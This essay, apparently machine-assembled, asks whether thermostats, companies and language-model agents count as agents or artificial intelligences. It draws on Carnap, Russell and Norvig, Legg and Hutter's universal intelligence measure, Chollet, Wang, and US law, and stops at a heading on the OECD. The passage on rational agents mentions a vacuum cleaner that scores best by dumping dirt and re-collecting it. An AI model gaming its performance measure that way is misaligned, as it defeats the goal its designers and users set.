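# What counts as intelligence, artificial intelligence, superintelligence and an agent: the cases of organisations and thermostats

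## The words, the test cases and the argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, and the term also refers to the machines. In this field, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue goals. A superintelligence would be an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. None of these terms has a single accepted definition. In *Intelligent Agents*, an introductory chapter for students, Wooldridge found that researchers generally felt autonomy was central to being an agent but agreed on little else about what an agent is.

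The looseness of the words starts to matter when people apply them to organisations. Companies and states take in information, make decisions and act on them. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that people already share the world with artificial creatures that behave as intelligent agents, namely corporations. But the grounds for counting a company seem to apply to a thermostat too, and few people want to call a thermostat an artificial intelligence. Whether that is a reason to exclude companies, to change the definition or to do neither depends partly on what the definition is for.

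### What a definition can do

Some definitions report how people already use a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls these descriptive. A descriptive definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. A definition of "agent" that covers thermostats is doubtful as a description of ordinary English, because hardly anybody calls a thermostat an agent.

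Other definitions stipulate what a word will mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "raimex", a made-up word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are rational by definition, so no fieldwork could show otherwise. An engineer who writes "in this manual, an agent is any device with a sensor and a switch" has made no mistake about agents, but she hasn't discovered anything about thermostats either.

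A definition can also set up a measurement. David Hitchcock, in a 2020 discussion of when people define things, mentions someone writing a labour-force survey, who needs a question to determine whether a person without paid work counts as unemployed. The unemployment rate then depends on that question, whatever "unemployed" meant before. Some definitions of intelligence work the same way. A researcher chooses a test and a way of scoring it, and people then argue about the scores.

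Any of these definitions can draw a sharp line or set out a scale. The International Astronomical Union drew a line in 2006 when it required a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts. Pluto fails, the other eight pass, and nothing counts as partly a planet. Temperature became a scale in stages, from "warm" to "warmer than" to 25 degrees centigrade. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought this progression typical of scientific concepts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*. A thermostat can score very low on a scale of agency, so nobody has to decide whether it is an agent. Anyone who turns a scale back into a line by picking a threshold has to defend that threshold.

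### Carnap's criteria

Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. In 1950 he set out four criteria for a good explication.

The new concept should be similar to the old one, keeping most of the uses people cared about. It need not keep them all. The word "fish" once included whales, and biologists were right to exclude them. The new concept should also be exact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap sympathised with Arne Naess's proposal that one expression is more precise than another if it allows only some of the other's readings. For example, "below 19.5 °C" allows only one of the many readings of "cold". The concept should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant appearing in many general statements, such as scientific laws or theorems. Finally, it should be simple, but simplicity only decides between candidates that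 do equally well on the other three criteria.

The criteria can conflict. A definition of "agent" that covers thermostats does worse on similarity, but it may do better on fruitfulness if it lets engineers treat a thermostat, an autopilot and a space probe with one theory. Mathematicians make similar trade-offs. They define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, which has the odd consequence that x is a member of a member of the pair. They accept this because the definition gives them the property they need, which is that ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ exactly when x = u and y = v. Counting thermostats as agents may be a similarly harmless oddity, or it may mean that the definition no longer captures what people wanted to define.

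Peter Strawson, another philosopher, pressed the second worry in 1963, objecting that to replace an everyday concept with an exact scientific one is "to change the subject". Someone who wonders whether a company really acts may not be satisfied to hear that it meets an engineer's definition of an agent. Carnap replied that many such puzzles come from the vagueness of everyday words and disappear when the words are made more precise.

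His own work on confirmation gives that reply some weight. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, and Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that innocent-looking assumptions about the word lead to an absurd result, that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found two concepts under the one word:

- E confirms H absolutely if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some fixed threshold.
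- E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) > P(H), so that the evidence has raised the probability at all.

A positive medical test might raise the chance of a rare disease from 1% to 10%. That is incremental confirmation but, with a threshold of 50%, not absolute confirmation. Hempel's absurd result combined premises about absolute confirmation with premises about incremental confirmation, and it no longer follows once we keep the two separate.

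"Agent" may be ambiguous in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that, in a very broad sense, anything that causes a change in something else acts on it, so agency is virtually everywhere. Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly, to mean the performance of intentional actions. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) also distinguish one who acts from one who acts in place of another with permission, as an estate agent does. An argument about companies proves nothing if it switches from one of these senses to another.

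### Russell and Norvig's agent

The broad definition that causes the trouble comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in a chapter called *Intelligent Agents*, the same title as Wooldridge's. They count a thing as an agent if it can be viewed as sensing its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through actuators. A sensor brings in information, as an eye or a camera does, and an actuator produces effects, as a hand or a motor does. The environment is everything outside the system that it senses and acts on.

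Between sensing and acting there is a rule. Write P* for the set of all histories of what the agent might have sensed so far, and A for the set of its possible actions. The rule is then a function

f : P* → A

which Russell and Norvig call the agent function and many researchers call a policy. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares: if the square it is on is dirty, it sucks, and otherwise it moves to the other square. One could in principle write out any such rule as a table, with a row for every history, though the table would be infinite unless one capped the length of the histories. The table describes behaviour from outside. Two machines with quite different insides can share it.

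Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent doesn't mention goals, which come in only when they ask what makes an agent rational. There they introduce a performance measure that scores what happens to the environment. The designer usually picks the measure, and can pick badly. For example, a vacuum cleaner that earns points for dirt collected per shift scores best by dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again. A rational agent chooses whatever action it can expect to score highest, given what it has sensed and what it knew at the start.

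Russell and Norvig acknowledge that their definition of an agent is very broad. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that senses "2 + 2 =" and chooses to display "4", but that this would hardly help anyone to understand the calculator. They offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. Franklin and Graesser complain that if the environment is whatever supplies input and takes output, every computer program is an agent. That is true, but it is a problem only for someone who wants the definition to separate agents from everything else. Kuipers cites the definition to show that corporations are intelligent agents, and so seems to use it for more than Russell and Norvig claimed it could do, though he adds that an intelligent agent must also represent knowledge and draw inferences.

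### Three cases

A thermostat, a company and a language-model agent all fit the definition, or at least one can view them as fitting it.

| | Thermostat | Company | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses through | a thermometer | sales figures, reports, staff who talk to customers | instructions, files, web pages, the results of its own commands |
| Decides by | two temperature thresholds | business processes and managers' judgement | a language model and the software around it |
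| Acts through | a switch | contracts, payments, its employees' work | files, commands, messages |
| Goal | a room at 20 °C | typically, value for shareholders | the task a user gives it |
| Maker | a manufacturer | founders, and the state that grants its charter | a software developer |

According to Kuipers, some of a company's knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its members. Some of its inference follows fixed procedures, and some begins with one person's decision, which colleagues check against the corporation's goals before the company acts on it.

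A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop. The model receives an instruction and writes a command, such as one to open a file or search the web. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model then writes its next command. Russell and Norvig's list of what a software agent senses (keystrokes, file contents, network packets) fits this arrangement well enough, although they had simpler programs in mind.

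The thermostat is simple enough to follow all the way round. Suppose that its set point, the value it has to maintain, is 20 °C, and that the heating goes on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C. On a winter evening the room is at 20.3 °C and the heating is off. Heat leaks out through the walls. At 20.0 °C nothing happens, nor at 19.6 °C. At 19.4 °C the thermostat closes a switch, the boiler fires and the radiators warm up. The room climbs back through 20.0 °C with the heating still on, and at 20.6 °C the switch opens and the cooling starts again. With T for the current temperature, the whole policy is:

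- if T < 19.5, heating on;
- if T > 20.5, heating off;
- otherwise, leave the heating as it is.

The last line is there because a single threshold at 20 °C would make the boiler start and stop with every small change in the reading. With that line, the current reading alone does not determine the action. At 20.0 °C the heating was off while the room cooled and on while it warmed, so the device needs at least one bit of memory. Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), in the section *Agent Design Space*, describes a thermostat of this kind, with two internal states (off and heating) and three states of the room (cold, comfortable and hot), which give six combinations. Wooldridge describes a simpler thermostat, with no memory, that turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off otherwise.

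*Agents Situated in Environments*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's book, says that a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as a pleasant room, though it arguably does not know that they are its preferences. Philosophers have argued at length over whether a thermostat has beliefs. One of Wooldridge's examples shows the thermostat's limits. Someone has left a door open, so the heating may have no effect, but the thermostat cannot detect the open door and will keep the heating on.

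### Where the system stops

"The thermostat" could mean several things, so one has to choose a system boundary (the line between the system being judged and its environment) before applying the definition.

In a heated house, what counts as a sensor, an actuator or the environment depends on where the agent's boundary is. If the agent is only the device on the wall, its sensor is the thermometer, its actuator is an electrical contact, and its environment includes the boiler and the room. If the agent is the whole heating system, it includes the boiler and the radiators and acts by giving off heat, and its environment is the air, the walls and the weather. If the agent is the house with its occupants, it senses cold feet and gas bills as well as temperature. It can also shut an open door and change the set point, which somebody outside the agent chooses when the agent is only the device.

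The goal depends on where the boundary is drawn. With the narrowest boundary, the goal is only 20 °C. With the widest, it is something like comfort at a price the family can afford, and 20 °C is one way to achieve it. Russell and Norvig's definition doesn't favour any particular boundary. Poole and Mackworth say that an agent consists of a body and controllers, which helps a little, but a boiler could be the thermostat's body or part of its surroundings. Franklin and Graesser add that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment, so a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in the dark. By the same reasoning, a disconnected thermostat on a workbench is not an agent there, because its switching has no effect.

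Companies and language-model agents raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A company's employees might be parts of it or people it deals with. A language-model agent might be the model alone, the model with its tools, or the model with its tools and the user who keeps correcting it.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the argument about organisations goes as follows.

1. Whatever senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal is an agent.
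2. If somebody made the agent, it is an artificial intelligence.
3. A company senses, decides and acts towards a goal, and people made it.
4. So a company is an agent and an artificial intelligence.
5. A thermostat senses, decides and acts towards a goal, and people made it.
6. So a thermostat is an agent and an artificial intelligence.

Step 1 is stricter than Russell and Norvig's definition because it mentions a goal, but the thermostat still satisfies it. Step 2 adds the word "intelligence" without any support from step 1. Steps 4 and 6 follow from the same two premises by the same reasoning, so anyone who calls a company an AI on these grounds has to call the thermostat one too, or explain how "decides" or "goal" means something different in step 3 than in step 5.

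There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept the result, as Franklin and Graesser did for agency. They wrote their own definition, under which an agent must also affect what it will sense later, noticed that a thermostat satisfied it, and kept the definition. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, in an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's book, lists a worm, a lamp and a corporation as examples of agents.

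One can reject the definition and start from a different concept, such as the capacity to act intentionally and for reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the standard conception of agency in philosophy. Steps 4 and 6 are then both unsupported, and anyone who thinks a company is an agent has to argue for that separately, using the theory of group agency.

One can instead keep the definition and add a condition, hoping that the company will meet it and the thermostat will not. Wooldridge does something like this when he distinguishes intelligent agents from other agents by requiring them to respond to changes in good time, take the initiative towards their goals and deal with other agents. Adding a condition to step 1 would mean that the thermostat is not an agent, while adding it to step 2 would leave the thermostat an agent but not an artificial intelligence.

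## Intelligence as a measurable ability

According to Step 2 of the argument about organisations, any agent that somebody has made is an artificial intelligence. Whether that is right depends on what intelligence is. One popular answer is that intelligence is an ability that a system can have more or less of, like strength.

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Legg and Hutter gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and others in their field. Some of these use terms that themselves need defining, such as "abstract thinking" in Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking". The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon counted knowledge possessed as well as the capacity for it, and Legg and Hutter ask in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) whether that would make a library intelligent.

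Many definitions of intelligence overlap. They tend to describe it as a property of an agent interacting with an environment, connect it with success at some goal, and require the agent to cope with different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter summarised these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They saw no need to mention learning, because the ability to learn is part of what lets an agent succeed in a wide range of environments.

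### The formula

To express the sentence mathematically, Legg and Hutter have the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. They use rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog, or to most machines. Whatever the task, the agent aims to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it. One of their examples has three possible observations: cold with a reward of 0, warm with a reward of 1, and hot with a reward of 0.3. The same scheme could describe a thermostat. They also point out that control theory uses this setup, under different names, to describe a controller and the thing it controls.

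The agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π)

- π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Nothing else about the agent enters the formula.
- μ is an environment with a goal built in, so "task" is a fair name for it. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
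- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers, but its next value is 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. When simple environments have more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

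An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. It might have an elaborate structure and still give full reward whatever the agent does, even if the agent does nothing.

### A thermostat on the scale

Suppose there are only three tasks, with descriptions of one, two and three bits (far shorter than any real ones).

| Task | Weight | Thermostat | General learner |
|---|---|---|---|
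| Keep a room warm | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Find the way out of a maze | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Win at noughts and crosses | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.45** | **0.70** |

The thermostat scores 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the learner scores 0.8 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.70. So the thermostat is less intelligent than the learner even though it controls heating better, which is the result most people would want from the measure. But its score is above zero, so on this account the thermostat has some intelligence, and the only question is how much.

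The result depends heavily on the weights. If the maze and the game took five and six bits to describe, their weights would be 1/32 and 1/64. The thermostat would still score 0.45, but the learner would drop to about 0.44, so the thermostat would now count as the more intelligent, although neither machine had changed.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that the full set of environments includes one that always gives full reward and another that never gives any. Every policy, including doing nothing, therefore scores strictly between 0 and 1.

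Legg and Hutter rank several agents by argument, without calculating their scores. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well at one task, which has little weight because it is complex, and fails at nearly everything else. It therefore ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. A thermostat is also a specialist, but it could outscore Deep Blue because describing a room takes a much shorter program than describing chess.

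AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. Legg and Hutter don't claim to know where humans rank. Much of the brain is set up for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might do better across such a wide range of environments.

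A company could also be given a score, since the formula needs only a policy, and a company whose staff can work out new tasks would probably score well above a thermostat. It is less clear what to score in the case of a language-model agent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress from human-level AI to superintelligence, argues that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure. Comparing AIXI with a trained model would require first giving AIXI the same training data. The choice of system boundary therefore affects the score, much as it affected the thermostat's goal.

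### Problems with the score

Nobody can calculate Υ, because it depends on K, and no program can find the length of the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test, and they use randomness as a comparison. A random sequence has no pattern, but nobody can check for every possible pattern, so people check for many. If passing those checks were the definition of randomness, a patterned sequence built to pass them would count as random. To test intelligence, they suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in a large sample of them, and replacing K with a measure of complexity that takes running time into account. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to develop such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledging that basing a practical test on a measure that is computable only in the limit is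 not straightforward.

That seems a good enough reply to the complaint about computability. The dependence on a reference machine is more serious. A task that has a short program on one computer may need a long one on another. The difference is at most a constant, the length of a program that lets the second computer imitate the first, and it often doesn't matter. But here ten extra bits divide a task's weight by about a thousand. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

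Leike and Hutter showed how badly the measure can go wrong without that restriction. Their method can be applied to the thermostat. Suppose that only the first action matters in some environment, where an agent gets full reward for ever if it turns the heating on and nothing for ever if it does anything else. A computer could simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum. We can choose a reference machine on which so many short programs describe this environment that it carries 0.999 of the total weight. A thermostat in a cold room turns the heating on and scores above 0.999, while a brilliant learner that starts with some other action scores below 0.001.

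They prove that something similar works for any policy a computer could follow. There is a reference machine on which doing nothing scores as close as you like to the maximum, and another on which AIXI scores close to zero. They conclude that the measure depends on the choice of machine.

One can object that these machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should be regarded as unnatural, but that requires a way to tell which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to rank universal computers by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because no stable ranking exists. One could instead require the chosen machine to be easy to translate to and from some standard machine, but then one would have to choose the standard.

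AIXI is easier to repair than the score. An AIXI with badly chosen starting assumptions may never learn to act well, because it never tries the actions that would prove them wrong. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding a good method of exploration alleviates this. That improves the agent, but it doesn't determine what weights to use when scoring a thermostat.

Some critics reject the preference for simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend the appeal with a story. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks you "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Every "yes" wins you the note, until the thirteenth, when he shoots you. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what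 you knew, and somebody who said "no" because he hadn't spotted the pattern was merely lucky. The story makes a good case that intelligence needs sensible assumptions as well as results, but it doesn't show that a program's length on some reference machine is the right way to decide which assumptions are sensible.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, note that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest, either by excluding the rest or by giving them less weight. Excluding them would invalidate many of the theorems about how well AIXI performs. It would also mean giving up the claim that the measure is independent of the human point of view, which Legg and Hutter had counted among its virtues. The benefit is that people would have to argue openly about which tasks matter. A thermostat would still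 have a place on the scale under either approach, because people care about keeping rooms warm.

### Learning rather than performance

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that a universal scale of intelligence makes sense. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who are good at running tend to be good at swimming and climbing too, but no human body can cope with the surface of Venus. Human thinking also has a limited scope. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. So Chollet thinks one has to choose a range of tasks before measuring intelligence, and for AI he would choose the human range.

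His other disagreement with Legg and Hutter matters more for the thermostat. He thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer who knows the task in advance can buy as much skill as she likes, by building in the answers or by supplying unlimited training data. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and the experience it has had. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the measure in words as roughly

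intelligence = speed of acquiring skills / (experience + knowledge + built-in structure)

with various ways of putting numbers to the terms. Say that two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million games with an expert's opening moves built in. They are equally skilled, and the first is far more intelligent.

A thermostat acquires no skill after it leaves the factory, so it scores zero on this measure. A more accurate sensor or better-chosen thresholds would not change that. A thermostat that learned how long the house takes to warm up, and started the boiler earlier on cold mornings, would score above zero.

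The AI researcher Pei Wang reaches a similar verdict by a different route. His definition, which is in Legg and Hutter's collection, makes intelligence the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) breaks the shortage down into three conditions:

- The system is finite, with limited room to store information and limited time to process it.
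- It is open, so nobody specified the content of its tasks before developing it.
- It works in real time.

Adapting then means using past experience to predict what will happen, and dividing limited resources among demands that have no limit.

A thermostat is finite and works in real time, but it is not open, because its one task was settled before anyone built it. It also doesn't adapt. If someone leaves the door open every evening for a year, it will run the heating on the last evening just as it did on the first. It does adjust to the temperature all the time, and a learner also follows a fixed policy in the formal sense, since such a policy covers everything the agent might ever experience. But a learner's policy uses more of its history. With its one bit of memory, the thermostat can't use anything that happened last week to improve what it does tonight. Any fixed controller of this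 kind scores zero under Chollet's and Wang's definitions, however well it does its job.

Companies do much better. They take on work that their founders never thought of, usually without enough time or information, and some of them learn from the results. Chollet says that companies, markets and science as an institution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people refuse to call them intelligent only because they aren't human-like enough.

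A language-model agent is harder to assess. It accepts tasks that nobody specified in advance, and when a command fails it can read the error message and try something else. But Chollet's measure would discount whatever the agent learns after training, because it has already been trained on a vast amount of text. And if the agent retains nothing from one task to the next, it adapts only within a task.

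Legg and Hutter object to including limited resources in the definition of intelligence. They argue that if every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to say so, and that if a future machine had practically unlimited computing power and could solve almost anything, it would be odd to deny that it was intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, does not count as intelligent on Wang's definition, though it has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's. They agree that the speed of learning from data matters, but say that their measure, universal intelligence, already reflects it, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way.

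*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a reasonable position on Chollet's proposal that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. One speaker doubts that this covers everything we ordinarily mean by intelligence. An old surgeon who has stopped learning new techniques, for example, still seems to have some intelligence. But the speaker finds it hard to deny that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence.

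### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is intelligent. He was criticising the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Block's machine passes by looking up its replies in a store of sensible answers, which people have prepared for every conversation that could arise within the time limit.

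Nobody could build this machine, because an alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 10^143 different strings of just 100 characters, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. But its table of replies would be finite, so the machine is logically possible. Any intelligence that went into the replies would belong to the people who wrote them, and most people feel that the machine would have none of its own.

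The same difficulty affects universal intelligence. An agent's score depends only on its policy, so a table of stored actions gets the same score as a clever agent that behaves identically. Leike and Hutter prove that even a finite table can score close to the maximum. Their version of the measure gives later rewards less and less weight, so a table can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do for enough opening steps and repeating any single action after that.

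Legg and Hutter accept the consequence. If a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. That is sensible for an engineer who wants powerful machines, but less satisfying to somebody who wants to know whether the machine is intelligent or only has the effects of intelligence. Chollet's measure gives the answer Block wanted, that the machine with the table is not intelligent, because everything in the table is built-in knowledge and the machine acquires no skill. Wang's definition also excludes the machine, because it has an answer ready for everything and so has no shortage of knowledge to overcome.

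The thermostat is also a lookup table, with a row for each of the six combinations of its own state and the room's. If Block's machine lacks intelligence because it only looks up answers, then so does the thermostat, and it still would if its table let it do far more. Legg and Hutter's view implies that the machine and the thermostat differ only in how much they can do.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

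Newer proposals haven't settled the matter. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) starts from a deliberately broad definition that counts anything that takes input, processes it and gives output as an intelligence. This excludes a hydrogen atom but includes neural networks and even simple functions, so a thermostat certainly counts. The paper accepts that the definition is intuitively flawed but defends it as a useful foundation. Carnap's criteria allow this kind of trade-off between intuition and usefulness.

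*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more of them. A system is intelligent with respect to a concept if a chosen set of judges or tests can't distinguish its examples from the originals by more than a small margin. A system can therefore be intelligent about one concept and not another. Ng cites pigeons that learned in 15 to 30 days to classify breast-cancer slides with up to 95% accuracy, though pigeons can't write code. The definition doesn't require learning, and memorised answers count, so Block's machine would qualify. A fixed program that solves calculus problems is highly intelligent about calculus, and by the same reasoning a thermostat is intelligent about switching the heating. The definition is broad, and Ng also applies it to a company that keeps releasing products under one brand identity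 and to a species that reproduces.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses Carnap's four criteria to judge six definitions, including reward maximisation, adaptation and learning efficiency. He thinks the most promising one defines intelligence as the ability to predict, but finds that it doesn't explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. His definition therefore combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. An ordinary thermostat doesn't seem to meet this definition, because it benefits its owner without predicting anything.

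Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it may be unrealistic to expect a single universal definition of intelligence. He treats intelligence as a mixture of factors, such as learning, reasoning, knowledge, achieving goals and using resources efficiently, each of which comes in degrees. This helps explain why well-informed people disagree so sharply about language models. One group of researchers called GPT-4 an early form of artificial general intelligence because of the breadth of what it could do, while Yann LeCun, focusing on reasoning and planning, said that AI systems were not as smart as a cat. Nguyen suggests that such debates would be clearer if English had a separate word for each kind of intelligence. Step 2 of the argument would also need those words, because a thermostat has a little of the intelligence that consists in achieving goals and none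 of the kind that consists in learning. Calling it an artificial intelligence is therefore defensible in the first sense but false in the second.

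## What makes an intelligence artificial

In step 2 of the argument about organisations, an agent counts as an artificial intelligence if somebody made it. This uses "artificial" to mean "made on purpose", which is one of the word's two meanings. A reservoir is an artificial lake in this sense, though its water is ordinary. An artificial heart is also artificial in the second sense, because it is a machine that does the work of an organ. The two usually go together, but people make companies on purpose, and companies are not machines.

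Founders create a company on purpose by choosing its aims, dividing up the work and registering it, so it is artificial in the way a reservoir is. But if people do most of its sensing, deciding and acting, it isn't made of machinery. When Kuipers calls corporations artificial creatures, he can only mean that people created them.

An intelligence can be made on purpose without being artificial. Many parents have a child on purpose, but nobody calls the child's intelligence artificial, presumably because the parents didn't design how the child thinks. Founders do design some of how a company makes decisions, such as a rule that two people must check every large payment, but they don't design the minds of the people who do the checking. If a company buys well until its best buyer resigns and badly afterwards, most of the intelligence behind its good purchases was hers, and so wasn't artificial.

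States vary more in how they began. Delegates wrote a constitution for the United States in 1787, whereas the English state grew out of conquests, customs and statutes over centuries, without anyone designing the whole. If being made on purpose is what makes an intelligence artificial, the United States is a better candidate than England. It seems odd for a state's status as an artificial intelligence to depend on whether someone designed it.

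The thermostat is artificial in both senses. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to do so with the word "intelligence".

### From Dartmouth to the four approaches

The field of artificial intelligence got its name in 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a workshop on the subject at Dartmouth College for the following summer. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. According to Nguyen, the proposal described machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems and improve themselves, but it did not define intelligence, because its aim was to get funding. The name was a practical alternative to "automata studies" and "complex information processing". Researchers then worked on particular abilities, and what they counted as intelligence changed as machines succeeded at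 tasks that had once seemed hard.

The Dartmouth conjecture is about machines, so it doesn't cover a company of people. Such a company relies on its employees' ability to learn rather than simulating human learning.

McCarthy later defined artificial intelligence as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, especially intelligent computer programs. He described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, and thought that people, many animals and some machines have it in different kinds and degrees. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition and has much the same implication for the thermostat. The thermostat achieves a goal, but the computational part consists of comparing one number with two others. Under McCarthy's definition, that could count as a tiny degree of intelligence or none.

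Russell and Norvig sorted the definitions they found into four approaches, according to whether a definition concerns thinking or acting and whether it compares the system with humans or with an ideal of rationality.

- **Thinking humanly.** The system should reach its answers by the steps a person would take. A thermostat doesn't. A company passes far too easily, because most of its thinking is human thinking.
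- **Acting humanly.** The system should behave as a person would, as in the Turing test. A thermostat can't hold a conversation. A company can pass by sitting an employee down at the keyboard, so the test only makes sense if nobody is hiding in the machine.
- **Thinking rationally.** The system should reason correctly, as formal logic prescribes. One can write the thermostat's policy as an argument (it is below 19.5 °C; if it is below 19.5 °C, the heating should be on; so the heating should be on), but the argument has a single step and the manufacturer supplied the rule.
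- **Acting rationally.** The system should do whatever it can expect to work best, given what it knows. Russell and Norvig prefer this approach, and the thermostat does surprisingly well on it. Even when somebody has left a door open, turning the heating on may be the best choice on the evidence it has.

None of the four ways of understanding intelligence explains what "artificial" means. They all assume that the candidate is a machine. Legislators can't assume that, because a law has to identify what it applies to.

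### The definition in US law

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), a chapter of federal law from January 2021, defines artificial intelligence at 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). The first sentence of the definition describes what kind of thing an AI is and what it can do. The second describes how AI systems work, in three clauses labelled (A) to (C).

| Words of the statute | Thermostat | Company run by people |
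|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Yes | No |
| "human-defined objectives" | Yes, somebody chose 20 °C | Yes, founders and owners choose them |
| "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence an environment | Yes, it decides when to heat the room | Yes |
| (A) "perceive real and virtual environments" | Yes, if reading a thermometer is perceiving | Yes |
| (B) "abstract such perceptions into models" by automated analysis | No | Partly, since people do much of the analysis |
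| (C) "use model inference to formulate options" | No, the manufacturer fixed both options | Partly, for the same reason |

The thermostat satisfies the definition's opening sentence but fails clause (B), because it turns a temperature into "cold" or "not cold" and builds no model of the room, the weather or the people in the house. Its one bit of memory could arguably be called a model, but the thermostat would still have to formulate options to satisfy clause (C).

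The second sentence, however, is worded as a description of what artificial intelligence systems do, so a reader could take it as background to the opening sentence instead of as a further requirement. On that reading, the thermostat is an artificial intelligence in US law. The fact that it never learns wouldn't exclude it, since the same chapter defines machine learning separately, as one application of artificial intelligence.

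The company does not meet the "machine-based" requirement but could meet most of the others, and it fits the phrase about using "machine and human-based inputs". An executive order of September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but the legal news site Mondaq reports that it leaves this definition in force for now.

### The OECD's revision

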